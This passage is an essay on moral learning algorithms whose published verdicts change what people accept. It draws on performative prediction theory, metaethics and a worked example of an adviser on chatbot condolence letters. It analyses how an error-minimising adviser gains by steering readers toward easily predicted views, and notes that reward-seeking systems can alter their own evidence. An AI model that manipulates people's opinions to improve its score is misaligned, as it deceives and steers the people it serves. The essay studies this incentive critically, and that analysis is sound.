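# Can moral learning algorithms cope when the learner's own actions change what is true?

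## Fixed truths and truths that depend on the learner

A moral learning algorithm is a procedure that estimates, from data, what is right, fair, acceptable or worth wanting. Cognitive scientists build them to model how children come to know what people owe one another. Computer scientists build them so that a machine can answer moral questions, or behave tolerably, without a programmer writing out every rule. Both groups took their methods from fields where estimating something does not change it. Lead, for example, melts at the same temperature before and after a program estimates its melting point. But a verdict about what is acceptable can change what is acceptable, because people read it, act on it and may come to accept something they used to reject.

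Researchers can study how the data respond to the algorithm using mathematics and experiments. It is a separate question whether the moral truth changes with the data or stays fixed while opinion drifts, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

### Learning from examples

Take the lead first. An engineer heats small samples to various temperatures and writes down, for each, the temperature and whether the sample melted. Those records are the examples. The program also has a set of hypotheses, in this case every claim of the form "lead melts at t degrees". For each value of t it counts how often the claim and the records disagree, and it keeps the value with the fewest disagreements. Modern systems have billions of adjustable numbers where this one has a single t, and they use subtler measures of error than a count, but the scheme is much the same. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative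 Prediction: Past and Future*, write the quantity that the program tries to make small as

$$\text{Risk}(\theta, D) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

Here θ is the hypothesis, z is one example, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for the error that θ makes on z. The examples come from D, a probability distribution over everything the engineer might record, and the risk is the average loss over D. The program has only a finite sample from D and relies on it to resemble whatever D will produce next.

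The learner is the algorithm or agent that estimates an answer and then publishes it or acts on it. The target is the truth it is trying to estimate. In the formula, the data distribution D stays the same whichever θ the learner picks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the assumption of an "immutable data-generating process impervious to any model's predictions". It remains the normal starting point. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists a fixed data distribution among the assumptions of widely used supervised models, which learn from examples with the right answer attached.

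The assumption that the truth is fixed fails in ordinary commerce. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender whose model predicts who will default. The lender charges risky applicants more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Economists worried about this kind of feedback long before machine learning existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast causes activity that changes the outcome it predicts. He thought this distinguished forecasts of social events from forecasts of natural ones. In machine learning, the mathematical study of such feedback is called performative prediction, after *Performative Prediction* (2020) by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues.

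### Three moral learners

The most fully worked-out example comes from cognitive science. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, treat a person's moral theory as a set of weights on other people's welfare. In the simplest version that allows for any concern about others, person i ranks an outcome s by

$$U_i(s) = (1-\gamma_i)\,R_i(s) + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij}\, R_j(s).$$

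R is each person's own welfare in that outcome, γ is how far i cares about others as against herself, and α<sub>ij</sub> is how much she cares about j in particular. Nobody could learn a separate α for every human being, so the model derives them from a few principles:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_{p} w_i^p\, f^p(i,j).$$

Each f is 1 if i and j have a certain relation and 0 otherwise. The relations are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (friends who help each other) and indirect reciprocity (membership of a wider cooperative circle). The w's are i's weights on these relations, and φ covers attachments that no principle explains, such as a child's love for a caregiver.

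A child observes only what adults choose and how they judge. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer the adults' weights from these observations, giving more credence to weights that make the observed choices likely. It is hierarchical because it estimates each group's average weights together with the weights of each member, so the child can learn something about one aunt from a few observations of another. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues ran the model on a simulated society of 20 agents, in which the learner mostly saw the behaviour of her own kin and group. She quickly came close to their weights but stayed quite unsure about the out-group's.

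Up to this point the learner has an ordinary target. What the adults value is a fact about the adults, and the child's guess does not shift it. But she also has to settle on weights of her own, and for those the model contains no answer key. It gives her preferences about which values to hold. One of them, external alignment, has her choose weights w<sub>L</sub> that maximise

$$-\sum_i \alpha_{L,i}(\hat{w}_L) \sum_p (w_L^p - w_i^p)^2,$$

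which means moving towards the weights of the people she values, in proportion to how much she values them. How much she values them depends on her current weights, ŵ<sub>L</sub>. So a child who starts out loving one parent takes on that parent's values, through them begins to value other people, and then moves partly towards those people's values too. With a strong attachment she ends up with her caregiver's weights, and with a weak one she ends near the average of her group. The model also includes internal alignment, in which she revises her principles to fit her attachments: a prejudiced father who learns that his own child is gay may come to put less weight on the in-group and more on everyone.

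The researchers then had each generation of learners observe the behaviour of the previous one. When they introduced a moral exemplar with impartial values, who reached 25 or 75 per cent of the agents, the society's weights shifted within a generation and the shift carried over to later ones. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues offer this as an account of how morals change. They do not claim that the mechanism favours better morals, and it can also spread worse ones.

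Other moral learners start from people's moral judgments. Delphi, the subject of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), is a language model that answers moral questions in plain English. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), its developers further trained a general language model on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments about everyday situations, from five crowd-sourced collections. Visitors to its web page could type in any question and receive a label and a short judgment. In practice, Delphi's target was the judgment the annotators would have given.

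A learner may also infer a reward function, a numerical score over outcomes that an agent tries to maximise. In inverse reinforcement learning, the algorithm observes behaviour and infers which reward function the behaviour seems to serve. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) applied this method to an online soup-making game in which people could share onions with another player, and inferred separate reward functions for participants who identified as Latino and as White. The reward for altruism was higher for the Latino participants, who had also shared more. An artificial agent could then adopt either function.

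Whether any of this is learning morality, or only learning about people's moralities, depends on what counts as getting it right. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, starts from the point that "learning is a success term", meaning that nobody can learn a falsehood. It therefore seems that researchers must choose a moral theory before they can study moral learning. Railton postpones the choice by listing what inquirers with rival theories have in common. They aim to be impartial, general and consistent, they do not appeal to anyone's special authority, and they expect their conclusions to guide thought and action. Science shares all of these features, but morality is also directly concerned with harm and benefit to those affected.

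Railton also holds that moral learners, like other learners, improve by noticing when experience differs from what they expected, and that they can thereby reach evaluations their community does not share. If so, a survey of the community cannot settle whether they have succeeded. An influential adviser's opinion cannot settle this either, given the bar on special authority. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, make a similar complaint about the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game that asked people whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A car whose choices match those answers agrees on average with the people who responded, but this does not show that it chooses rightly.

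### Four things that an action can change

A learner that publishes its answers, or acts on them, can disturb its own inquiry in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

| Effect | What the action changes | In a laboratory | For a moral learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence effect | Which data reach the learner | A physicist tries only low temperatures | An adviser hears back only from people who took the advice |
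| Circumstance effect | The situation to which a fixed principle applies | Higher pressure makes the sample melt at a higher temperature | A son moves in with his mother on the adviser's word; she comes to rely on him, and leaving would now hurt her |
| Attitude effect | Attitudes or practices that, on some views, make the verdict true | None for a law of nature | Readers of a verdict come to accept what it permits |
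| Choice effect | The truth itself, through the act of choosing | None for a law of nature | Someone promises to come on Friday and now owes it |

The physicist faces both the evidence and circumstance effects in full. If she tries only low temperatures, she may be badly wrong about the melting point, but her choice doesn't change it. Raising the pressure does change the temperature at which her sample melts, so she needs a hypothesis that says at what temperature lead melts under a given pressure. That relation held before she changed the pressure. A moral learner can often include circumstances in a hypothesis in the same way. If the principle is "do not abandon people who depend on you", then the mother's new reliance creates a case where the principle applies, without changing the principle itself.

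This distinction differs from a famous one drawn by the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that classifying people changes them. In his example, doctors introduced the diagnosis of multiple personality, some patients took on the associated symptoms, and the doctors had to revise their idea of the condition. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, quotes Hacking's conclusion that "the targets of the natural sciences are stationary" while those of the social sciences move. Tsou (2025) sets out the same contrast, with quarks, electrons and sulfur on one side and people diagnosed with depression on the other.

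Khalidi doubts that the contrast holds. People classified the tuberculosis bacillus as a cause of disease and made a vaccine, which changed the fate of the bacillus. Hacking answered that the vaccine, not our words, kills the bacillus. Khalidi replies that words alone seldom change people either, because it is the treatment following from the label that changes them. His best example is the dog. Humans probably picked out the tamer wolves, bred from them, and in time had still tamer animals, along with new breeds and new names for them.

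Khalidi seems right not to draw the line between the natural and the human. But his examples still allow a narrower contrast, between particular facts and general principles. Some 15,000 years of breeding changed wolves but not the laws of heredity that made the breeding work. People's actions change particular facts in both biology and ethics, and the lender's defaults are also facts of this kind. Ethics would differ if people's actions could also change a principle or a standard of correctness, and only the attitude and choice effects could do that.

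Attitude effects are hard to distinguish from circumstance effects by behaviour alone. In the soup game, a computer-controlled partner helped some participants in the second round but not others. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* reports that those who got help shared significantly more in the third round, while the rest shared about as much as before. The program therefore changed the behaviour from which a reward learner would infer what people value. The increase in onions shared fits either of two explanations. The players may have come to care more about sharing, which would be an attitude effect. Or they may have valued returning favours all along and the bot merely gave them one to return, which would be a circumstance effect.

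### What makes a verdict true

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and what, if anything, makes them true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) defines realism modestly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them succeed. Many realists hold a stronger view, which is the one that matters for a learner. Here, "moral realism" means this stronger view, that basic moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, chooses or practises. Cuneo makes the idea more precise in *Moral Stance-Independence*. A fact is stance-independent if a complete account of what it consists in need not mention any attitude, actual or hypothetical.

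Suppose an adviser persuades a whole town that cruelty to strangers is harmless fun. For the realist, this changes the town's opinions but not the truth about cruelty, so the town is now more mistaken. An algorithm that keeps fitting the town's opinions will become more mistaken too, even though its error measured against those opinions may fall.

A realist can accept that choices create duties. The encyclopedia entry opens with Nigel, who is obligated to keep his promise because he made it. A realist will say that the principle about promises was true all along and that Nigel's words made it apply to him. On this view, the choice effect is a special case of the circumstance effect. Realists can treat custom the same way. If people ought to show respect to the dead, and custom determines which gestures express respect, then a change in custom changes which gesture people owe. The restriction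 to *basic* truths is therefore important to the definition.

An attitude-dependent view, by contrast, holds that some moral or evaluative truths depend on attitudes, practices or choices. "Depend" here means that the attitudes make up the truth and do not merely bring it about. Cars depend on minds only in the weaker sense that minds produce them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* points out, and a parked car goes on existing without anyone's thoughts.

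That also shows why the attitude effect is not just the circumstance effect under another name. Formally, one could hold fixed the rule "whatever the community accepts is permissible" and treat acceptance as a circumstance. But when attitudes are only circumstances, say because people would feel hurt, the community can still be right or wrong about how much that hurt matters. It has no such further fact to consult when its attitudes make up the standard.

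Versions of constructivism disagree about whether moral truth depends on the learner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011, revised November 2025) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, so far as there are any, are not independent of what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. This agreement is hypothetical. In the versions that descend from Kant, the truth is independent of people's actual judgments, so an adviser who sways a real community does not change it, just as under realism. Some duties can still depend on a person's choices in these versions. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian constructivist, holds that people take on special obligations through roles in which they value themselves. In the entry's example, Camille is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and each role gives her duties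 that others lack. The roles bind her only if she endorses them on reflection, and a test of universality limits what she can endorse, so a member of the Mafia cannot create a duty to murder by identifying with the job.

Sharon Street's version is more vulnerable to this problem. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) summarise her as holding that a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view. If that point of view consists of the values a particular person happens to have, then a learner that changes those values also changes which normative claims are true for that person.

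Response-dependence treats moral properties somewhat as many people treat being funny. An act is wrong if it tends to draw disapproval from suitable people in suitable conditions. Whether an adviser can change what is wrong by changing people depends on who the suitable people are. If they are people as they are today, a population that the adviser has altered by next year will misjudge. If they are whoever is around at the time, the truth changes with the population. Requiring people to be calm and fully informed gives the truth some protection, because an adviser who supplies a missing fact only brings people closer to the response that already counted. But an adviser who changes what people would feel when fully informed does change what is wrong.

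Convention-based views make moral truth depend most on the learner's actions. They hold that some or all moral requirements exist because people in a society follow them and expect one another to, so an action that changes the practice also changes the requirement. A change in one learner's estimate doesn't change the requirement unless people act on it and the practice changes.

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that if moral realism is false, there is no ground truth in ethics against which to test a machine. That is true on some of the views they discuss. Emotivists hold that moral claims express feelings and so are neither true nor false, and error theorists hold that they are all false. On both views, a change in people's attitudes can alter poll results but cannot make a moral claim true. But the argument gives too little attention to constructivists, who reject strong realism and still think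 that moral questions have correct answers. LaCroix and Luccioni allow that there may be facts about social conventions, but they say that people who build ethics benchmarks do not usually think they are measuring these. Builders who did mean to measure them would have a ground truth to test against, but their own product might change it.

### The adviser and the condolence letter

For example, a community might have no settled view on whether it is all right to let a chatbot write a letter of condolence. An adviser with many readers publishes a figure p, between 0 and 1, for how acceptable the practice is, and some people change their minds after reading it. The target is defined as the share of the community that accepts the practice *after* reading p. The adviser's error is the gap between p and that share.

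The response rule gives the target that would result from each answer the learner might give. Here, that is the share who would accept the practice if the adviser published 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9. For the melting point of lead, the rule is flat because the target is the same for every answer. For the letters, it could rise with p if readers defer to the adviser, or fall if they dislike being told what to think.

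The stipulation gives the learner a changing target but doesn't show that the target is a moral truth. Someone who thinks that etiquette and much of ethics rest on convention might take the share as a rough measure of whether the practice really is acceptable in that community. A realist would say that the share measures only opinion, and that an adviser whose figure always matches it has become very good at predicting opinions it helped to shape.

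Yet the realist also has to consider what share of condolence letters chatbots write. While almost everyone writes these letters themselves, a widow who receives one will assume that the sender searched for the words, so a chatbot's letter deceives her. Once most letters come from chatbots and everybody knows it, she has much less reason to assume this. The rule against deceiving the bereaved is the same, but sending a chatbot's letter no longer breaks it. A neighbour who promised her a letter in his own words still owes her one, whatever share the adviser reports.

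## Retraining until the answer agrees with its own effects

Once readers react to the adviser's figure for condolence letters, the survey behind the figure is out of date. The usual remedy in machine learning is to collect new data and train again. Suppose that after the adviser publishes p, the share of the community that accepts chatbot letters is

$$m(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.$$

In this hypothetical example, readers partly defer to the adviser. Twenty percent of them accept the practice even if the adviser publishes a figure of 0, and each ten-point increase in that figure raises acceptance by five percentage points.

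The adviser begins by publishing 0.2. It surveys its readers, finds that 30 per cent now accept the practice, and publishes 0.3. The next survey shows 35 per cent, so it publishes 0.35, and after that 0.375. Each figure is half as far from 0.4 as the one before. If the adviser publishes 0.4, then 40 per cent will accept the practice, and it will have no reason to change the figure.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues worked out the general theory of this process, including a condition that guarantees that retraining will settle on an answer. They also showed that this answer need not be the one with the least error. In the adviser's case, the two answers are far apart.

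### Self-consistent and optimal answers

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replace the fixed distribution D with a response rule D(θ), the distribution of examples that results when the learner deploys the model θ. For the adviser, θ is the published figure p, and each example is one member of the community, recorded as 1 if she accepts the practice and 0 if she doesn't. An example drawn from D(p) is therefore 1 with probability m(p). The response depends only on the current figure, so publishing 0.3 leads to 35 per cent acceptance whatever the adviser published before. Real communities are also influenced by earlier figures, and later versions of the theory allow for that.

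A model's error after people have reacted to it is its performative risk:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

θ appears twice on the right because the model makes the predictions and also helps to produce the data that test them. A learner could therefore look for either of two things:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_{PS})), \qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)).$$

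θ<sub>PS</sub> is a self-consistent answer, which the technical papers call a performatively stable point. Once people have reacted to it, no other answer fits the resulting data better. θ<sub>PO</sub> is the performatively optimal answer. It has the lowest error when each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.

Retraining looks for self-consistency. In each round the learner finds the best model for the data that its last model produced,

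$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta_t)),$$

and it stops changing only when this gives back the model it already has.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that self-consistency is also easier to check than optimality. The learner collects data after deployment, fits a new model and checks whether it matches the old one. To confirm that an answer is optimal, it would need to know how people would have reacted to every other answer. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what we believe. An adviser that publishes 0.4 and then finds 40 per cent acceptance has confirmed its figure, but it has not learned that only 20 per cent would have accepted the practice if it had published 0.

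### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single self-consistent answer if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε is the feedback strength, an upper limit on how far the distribution of examples moves for each unit the model moves. The distribution's movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of data into another. For yes-or-no answers, this is the change in the share who say yes, so the adviser's ε is 0.5.

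The other two quantities describe the loss. γ is its strong convexity, a lower bound on how sharply it curves upwards as the model moves away from the best fit. The more sharply the loss curves, the less a given change in its slope moves its lowest point. β is its smoothness, which limits how much a change in the data can alter that slope. With squared error both are 2, so the ratio is 1 and the adviser meets the condition.

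To see why the condition works, imagine two copies of the adviser whose figures are a distance d apart. The data from their readers differ by at most εd. When each copy retrains on its own data, their new figures differ by at most β/γ times that. One round therefore turns a gap of d into a gap of at most (εβ/γ)d, which is smaller than d exactly when ε is below γ/β. Now let one of the copies start at the self-consistent answer. It stays there, and the other must close in on it:

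$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

The adviser's factor is 0.5, which is why its distance from 0.4 halved in each round.

Without the condition, retraining can go on for ever. Suppose readers are so contrary that m(p) = 1 − p. The figure 0.5 is self-consistent, but ε is now 1. An adviser that starts at 0.2 finds 80 per cent acceptance, publishes 0.8, finds 20 per cent acceptance and returns to 0.2. Other response rules have several self-consistent answers, or none. Even when feedback is weak, retraining can fail to settle if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with a linear loss in which the best model always lies at one end of the permitted range, and retraining jumps from end to end however small ε is.

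They also simulated a lender using real credit records. Applicants followed an invented rule, changing features such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when this feedback was weak and diverged when it was too strong.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees the whole distribution after each deployment. The researchers also proved a weaker result for a learner that sees only samples. If it has enough data and the feedback strength is below half of γ/β, it very probably gets close to the self-consistent answer and stays close. The adviser's 0.5 falls just outside this guarantee, but its case is simple enough to work out directly. If it polled 400 readers in each round, its figure would vary around 0.4, typically by about three percentage points.

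*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still lists the standard requirement for convergence, which is that feedback be weak relative to the curvature of the loss. It also cites findings that fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize the loops that arise when generative models train on the output of earlier models. The adviser could do something similar by adding some people who never read its advice to its survey. Its figure would settle sooner, but would no longer be the share of readers who accept the practice.

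### Why the most accurate adviser publishes zero

The adviser has a choice about how to measure its error. A common method is to pick a member of the community at random, record 1 or 0 for whether she accepts the practice, and take the squared difference from p. If a share m accepts it, the average of this is

$$m(1-m) + (m-p)^2.$$

The term m(1 − m) measures how divided the community is. It is largest when exactly half accept the practice, and for a given m no choice of figure can reduce it. The other term is the penalty for publishing a figure that differs from the share. Putting in m = 0.2 + 0.5p gives

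$$\text{PR}(p) = (0.16 + 0.3p - 0.25p^2) + (0.04 - 0.2p + 0.25p^2) = 0.20 + 0.1p.$$

| Published figure p | Share who then accept | Division, m(1 − m) | Penalty, (m − p)² | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The risk is lowest at p = 0, so an adviser that minimises its error will publish 0 even if it knows that 20 per cent of the community accept the practice. Compared with publishing 0.4, the false figure adds 0.04 to the adviser's risk, but readers who see a 0 become less divided and so easier to predict, which lowers the risk by 0.08. The table also shows that retraining increased the adviser's error. As the adviser moved from 0.2 towards 0.4, each figure was the best one for the latest survey, yet its performative risk rose from 0.22 to 0.24.

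The adviser pushes towards whichever kind of near-unanimity is easier to reach. If the response rule were 0.24 + 0.5p, it would still publish 0, and 24 per cent would accept the practice. If the rule were 0.26 + 0.5p, it would do best to publish 1, and 76 per cent would accept it. Two almost identical communities would end up on opposite sides of the question, for reasons unrelated to the bereaved or to anything else about condolence letters.

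Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction and on a feature x, which is either 1 or −1. The two values of x can represent two groups of people. The chance of a yes is ½ + μx + εθx, and the model predicts ½ + θx, so θ sets how far apart the predictions for the two groups are. The self-consistent value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, the self-consistent model predicts about 63 per cent for one group and 37 for the other, and both predictions come true. The optimal model predicts 70 and 30, but the results are 65 and 35. If the groups were younger and older readers of a moral adviser, the optimal adviser would overstate their disagreement and so increase it, because more uniform groups are easier to predict.

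Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that the two kinds of answer differ by at most 2L<sub>z</sub>ε/γ, where L<sub>z</sub> is the most that the loss can change for each unit of change in an example. They describe this as a small neighbourhood, which is true when feedback is weak. But for the adviser the limit is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the actual distance is 0.4.

### Learning and steering

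Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways in which a model can reduce its performative risk. Let φ be the model now in use, so that the current data come from D(φ), and let θ be a possible replacement. Then

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

The term before the bracket is the error that θ would have if nobody reacted to it. Reducing this error is learning. The bracket contains the change in error that people's reactions cause, and reducing error through that change is steering. The equation is true by cancellation, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say, but it shows whether a gain comes from learning, steering or both.

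Suppose the adviser is publishing 0.4 and considers switching to 0. If readers didn't react, 40 per cent of them would still accept a practice to which it had given a 0, and the adviser's error would rise from 0.24 to 0.40. By the standards of learning, that is a very bad move. But readers do react, and acceptance falls to 20 per cent, which brings the error down to 0.20. The switch reduces the error overall because the adviser gains more by steering readers (0.20) than it loses by being wrong about them (0.16).

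One could try to remove the incentive by changing the penalty to just (m − p)², the squared gap between the figure and the share. A figure of 0.4 would then have zero penalty, so it would be optimal as well as self-consistent. If the share stayed fixed, the division term would be the same for every figure, and the adviser would do best under either score by publishing the true share. Once readers react to the figure, the choice of score determines whether the adviser reports their opinion or pushes it towards an extreme.

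The new score works here only because there is a perfect figure for the adviser to publish. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that machine learning models usually can't fit everybody perfectly, and that this is why stable and optimal answers differ. Suppose half the community are older readers, 20 per cent of whom accept chatbot letters whatever the adviser publishes. The other half are younger readers, whose share is 0.4 + 0.5p. The adviser has to publish a single figure for everyone. Retraining settles at 0.4, midway between 20 per cent of the older readers and 60 per cent of the younger ones. But the average squared gap is smallest at 0.32, because publishing a lower figure brings the younger readers down to 56 per cent, closer to the older ones. So even under the new score, the adviser does better by making people more alike.

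Accuracy after publication is therefore a weaker achievement than it sounds. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) showed that a learner can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, however those predictions influence the data, and that such predictions are often undesirable. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, predictions can be perfectly calibrated and still have a high performative risk. Calibration means that the events a model rates at 40 per cent happen 40 per cent of the time, as with the adviser's 0.4. Requiring calibration would at least stop the adviser from publishing 0, since 20 per cent of readers would then accept the practice, but it would not establish whether bringing about 40 per cent acceptance was good.

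### The power to steer

An adviser whom nobody reads has a flat response rule and can only learn. The possible gain from steering grows with influence, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review a measure of this influence called performative power:

$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

U is the set of people who deal with a firm, and F is the set of changes the firm could make to its system. z(u) is a person's current data, and z<sub>f</sub>(u) is what her data would be if the firm made the change f. P is the average distance that the firm's most effective change would move people's data. For an adviser that now publishes 0.4, the most effective change is to publish 1, which raises acceptance from 40 to 70 per cent. If nobody stops accepting, three people in ten change their minds and P is 0.3.

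Under suitable conditions on the loss, a firm's gain over ordinary learning is at most a constant times its performative power, P. A firm with no performative power has to accept people's behavior as it is, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price for wheat.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner estimate how much Google could influence a shopping site's traffic. An experiment with a browser extension found that consistently moving a site down the search results could cut clicks on the top position by as much as 66 per cent. They assume that 80 per cent of the site's search visitors come from Google, that 70 per cent of those arrive while the site is among the top two results, and that the average effect is a fifth smaller than at the top. Multiplying these figures together suggests that Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's traffic. Only the figure for clicks comes from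 the experiment, and influence on moral opinions would have to be measured separately because they are harder to change than clicks.

Competition may limit this power. In one simple economic model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the greatest performative power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. That result should not reassure us much about moral advice. People in the model take on some burden when they change their data to get a service, so they will leave for a rival that demands less. A reader persuaded by an adviser usually bears no such burden and has no reason to leave. Two advisers that retrain on surveys of the same public may also publish much the same figure.

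### What each method has to know

By 2026 researchers had developed many methods for finding self-consistent and optimal answers. Kehrenberg and colleagues sort them by how much access to the response rule the learner needs.

| What the learner has | Typical method | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions to a limited number of real deployments | Trying out answers while keeping bounds on the error of the rest (bandit methods) | The optimal answer |
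| A simulator that supplies as many reactions as it wants | Repeated retraining, or repeated small corrections | A self-consistent answer |
| A formula for how each person's data change, and samples of the unchanged data | Minimising the error on the transformed samples | The optimal answer |
| A formula for the probability of every outcome under every answer | Following the slope of the performative risk itself | The optimal answer |

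Kehrenberg and colleagues class retraining as a method that needs a simulator, even though it uses no knowledge of why people react as they do. Their reason is that it can take many rounds, each with many new samples, which few organisations can manage in the real world. A round may also be slow. Traffic adjusts to a new route within hours, while borrowers may take years to adjust to a new lending rule. For the adviser, each extra round also means telling the whole community again what is acceptable.

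Bandit methods are named after slot machines, whose arms a gambler has to try to learn their payouts. These methods can reduce the number of real trials by reusing data. After publishing 0.4, the adviser can calculate from the same survey that a figure of 0.3 would have had an error of 0.25 if nobody had reacted. If the adviser knows that ε is at most 0.5, then moving its figure by 0.1 can shift the share by no more than five percentage points, and the error by no more than 0.05. The performative risk of publishing 0.3 must therefore lie between 0.20 and 0.30, and it is actually 0.23. Bounds like these sometimes let a learner rule out an answer without publishing it, but the learner must know ε, or a safe upper limit on it, in advance.

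The methods that use formulas are faster, but the formulas can misdescribe how people react. They usually come from fitting a model to earlier deployments, and if people respond in a way that no version of the model allows for, more data will not remove the error. Even with a correct formula, the optimum can be hard to find. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that performative risk can curve downwards even when the loss is well behaved and the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge. For the adviser, this happens whenever the slope of the response rule is between 0.5 and 1. The lowest risk is then always at 0 or 1, and an adviser that reduces risk by changing its figure in small steps may end up at the wrong one.

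Two papers make weaker assumptions about the response rule. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds converges to stability, whatever the response rule. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also avoids assuming that the response rule is continuous, and its method needs exponentially fewer deployments. The stable solution in this case is a mixture of models, from which the learner draws one at random each time.

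Regret measured "on the same data" is zero for an adviser that publishes 0.4 in every round, because no other fixed figure fits better when 40 per cent of readers accept the practice. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe *performative* regret, which compares the learner with the optimal answer and the data that answer would have produced. The same adviser has a performative regret of 0.04 in every round, and an algorithm that drives this regret down will learn to publish 0. Saying that a moral learner has low regret therefore tells us very little unless we know which kind is meant.

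Nearly all the experimental evidence for these methods comes from simulation. Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no dataset that records how a real population responds to different models, and they warn that collecting one could be expensive or even unethical. Most researchers instead take a fixed set of records and invent people's reactions to the model, as in the credit simulation. The theorems hold only for response rules that satisfy their assumptions, and nobody has shown that readers of moral advice follow such a rule.

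### Whether a moral learner may steer

The mathematics doesn't determine whether the adviser should publish 0.4 or 0. In some applications, the purpose of the prediction is to affect people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a doctor who learns from a model that a patient is likely to develop a condition and acts in time to prevent it. Some American school districts predict which students will fail to graduate so that they can help those students, and would be glad if the predictions turned out wrong. People agreed that illness and dropping out were bad before anyone trained a model, so the aim that steering serves here came from outside the learning process.

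If voters react to an election forecast, by contrast, the forecaster could model their reactions and publish a figure that allows for them. Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against this, even though it might make the forecast more accurate, because a forecast should be simple enough to audit and free of any attempt to manipulate voters. Their argument is at least as strong for an adviser on condolence letters, because readers may take a published verdict on the letters as a reason to accept or reject them, whereas voters know that a forecast is not a reason to prefer one candidate.

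A moral learner therefore needs a rule about steering in addition to its loss function. The rule could be a ban on counting any reduction in error that comes from changing people's views. Retraining satisfies that ban because each round takes the latest data as given. A more permissive rule would allow steering towards ends that people have justified on other grounds, as with the patients and the students. The learner would then need a way to identify those ends, which the accuracy of its predictions can't provide. Systems that act to earn a reward also need a rule about steering, because they can often change the evidence they use to learn what the reward is.

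Realists have reason to want the rule. If the letters are wrong because they deceive the bereaved, the adviser may fairly try to persuade people of this, but an adviser that minimises error pushes people towards whichever view is easier to predict. Others think that a community's acceptance makes the practice acceptable. On their view, the adviser that publishes 0 helps to make the practice less acceptable, and does so only because this improves its score. They too will probably want to say which influences on a community's attitudes are legitimate.

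Even if the adviser were banned from steering its readers, it would still influence them. When it published 0.2, 30 per cent of its readers accepted chatbot letters, and by the time retraining had settled, 40 per cent did, although the adviser never counted that change as a gain. The adviser also cannot settle how much influence it should have by asking its readers, because their answer may depend on what it has already told them.

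## Several self-consistent answers, or none

The adviser on condolence letters could settle at 0.4 because its community had only one figure that would still be correct after people had read it. Other communities have several such figures, and some have none. Where there are several, the adviser's first guess may determine whether the community ends up accepting or rejecting chatbot letters, and the adviser can be perfectly accurate in either case.

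### Why a published forecast can come true

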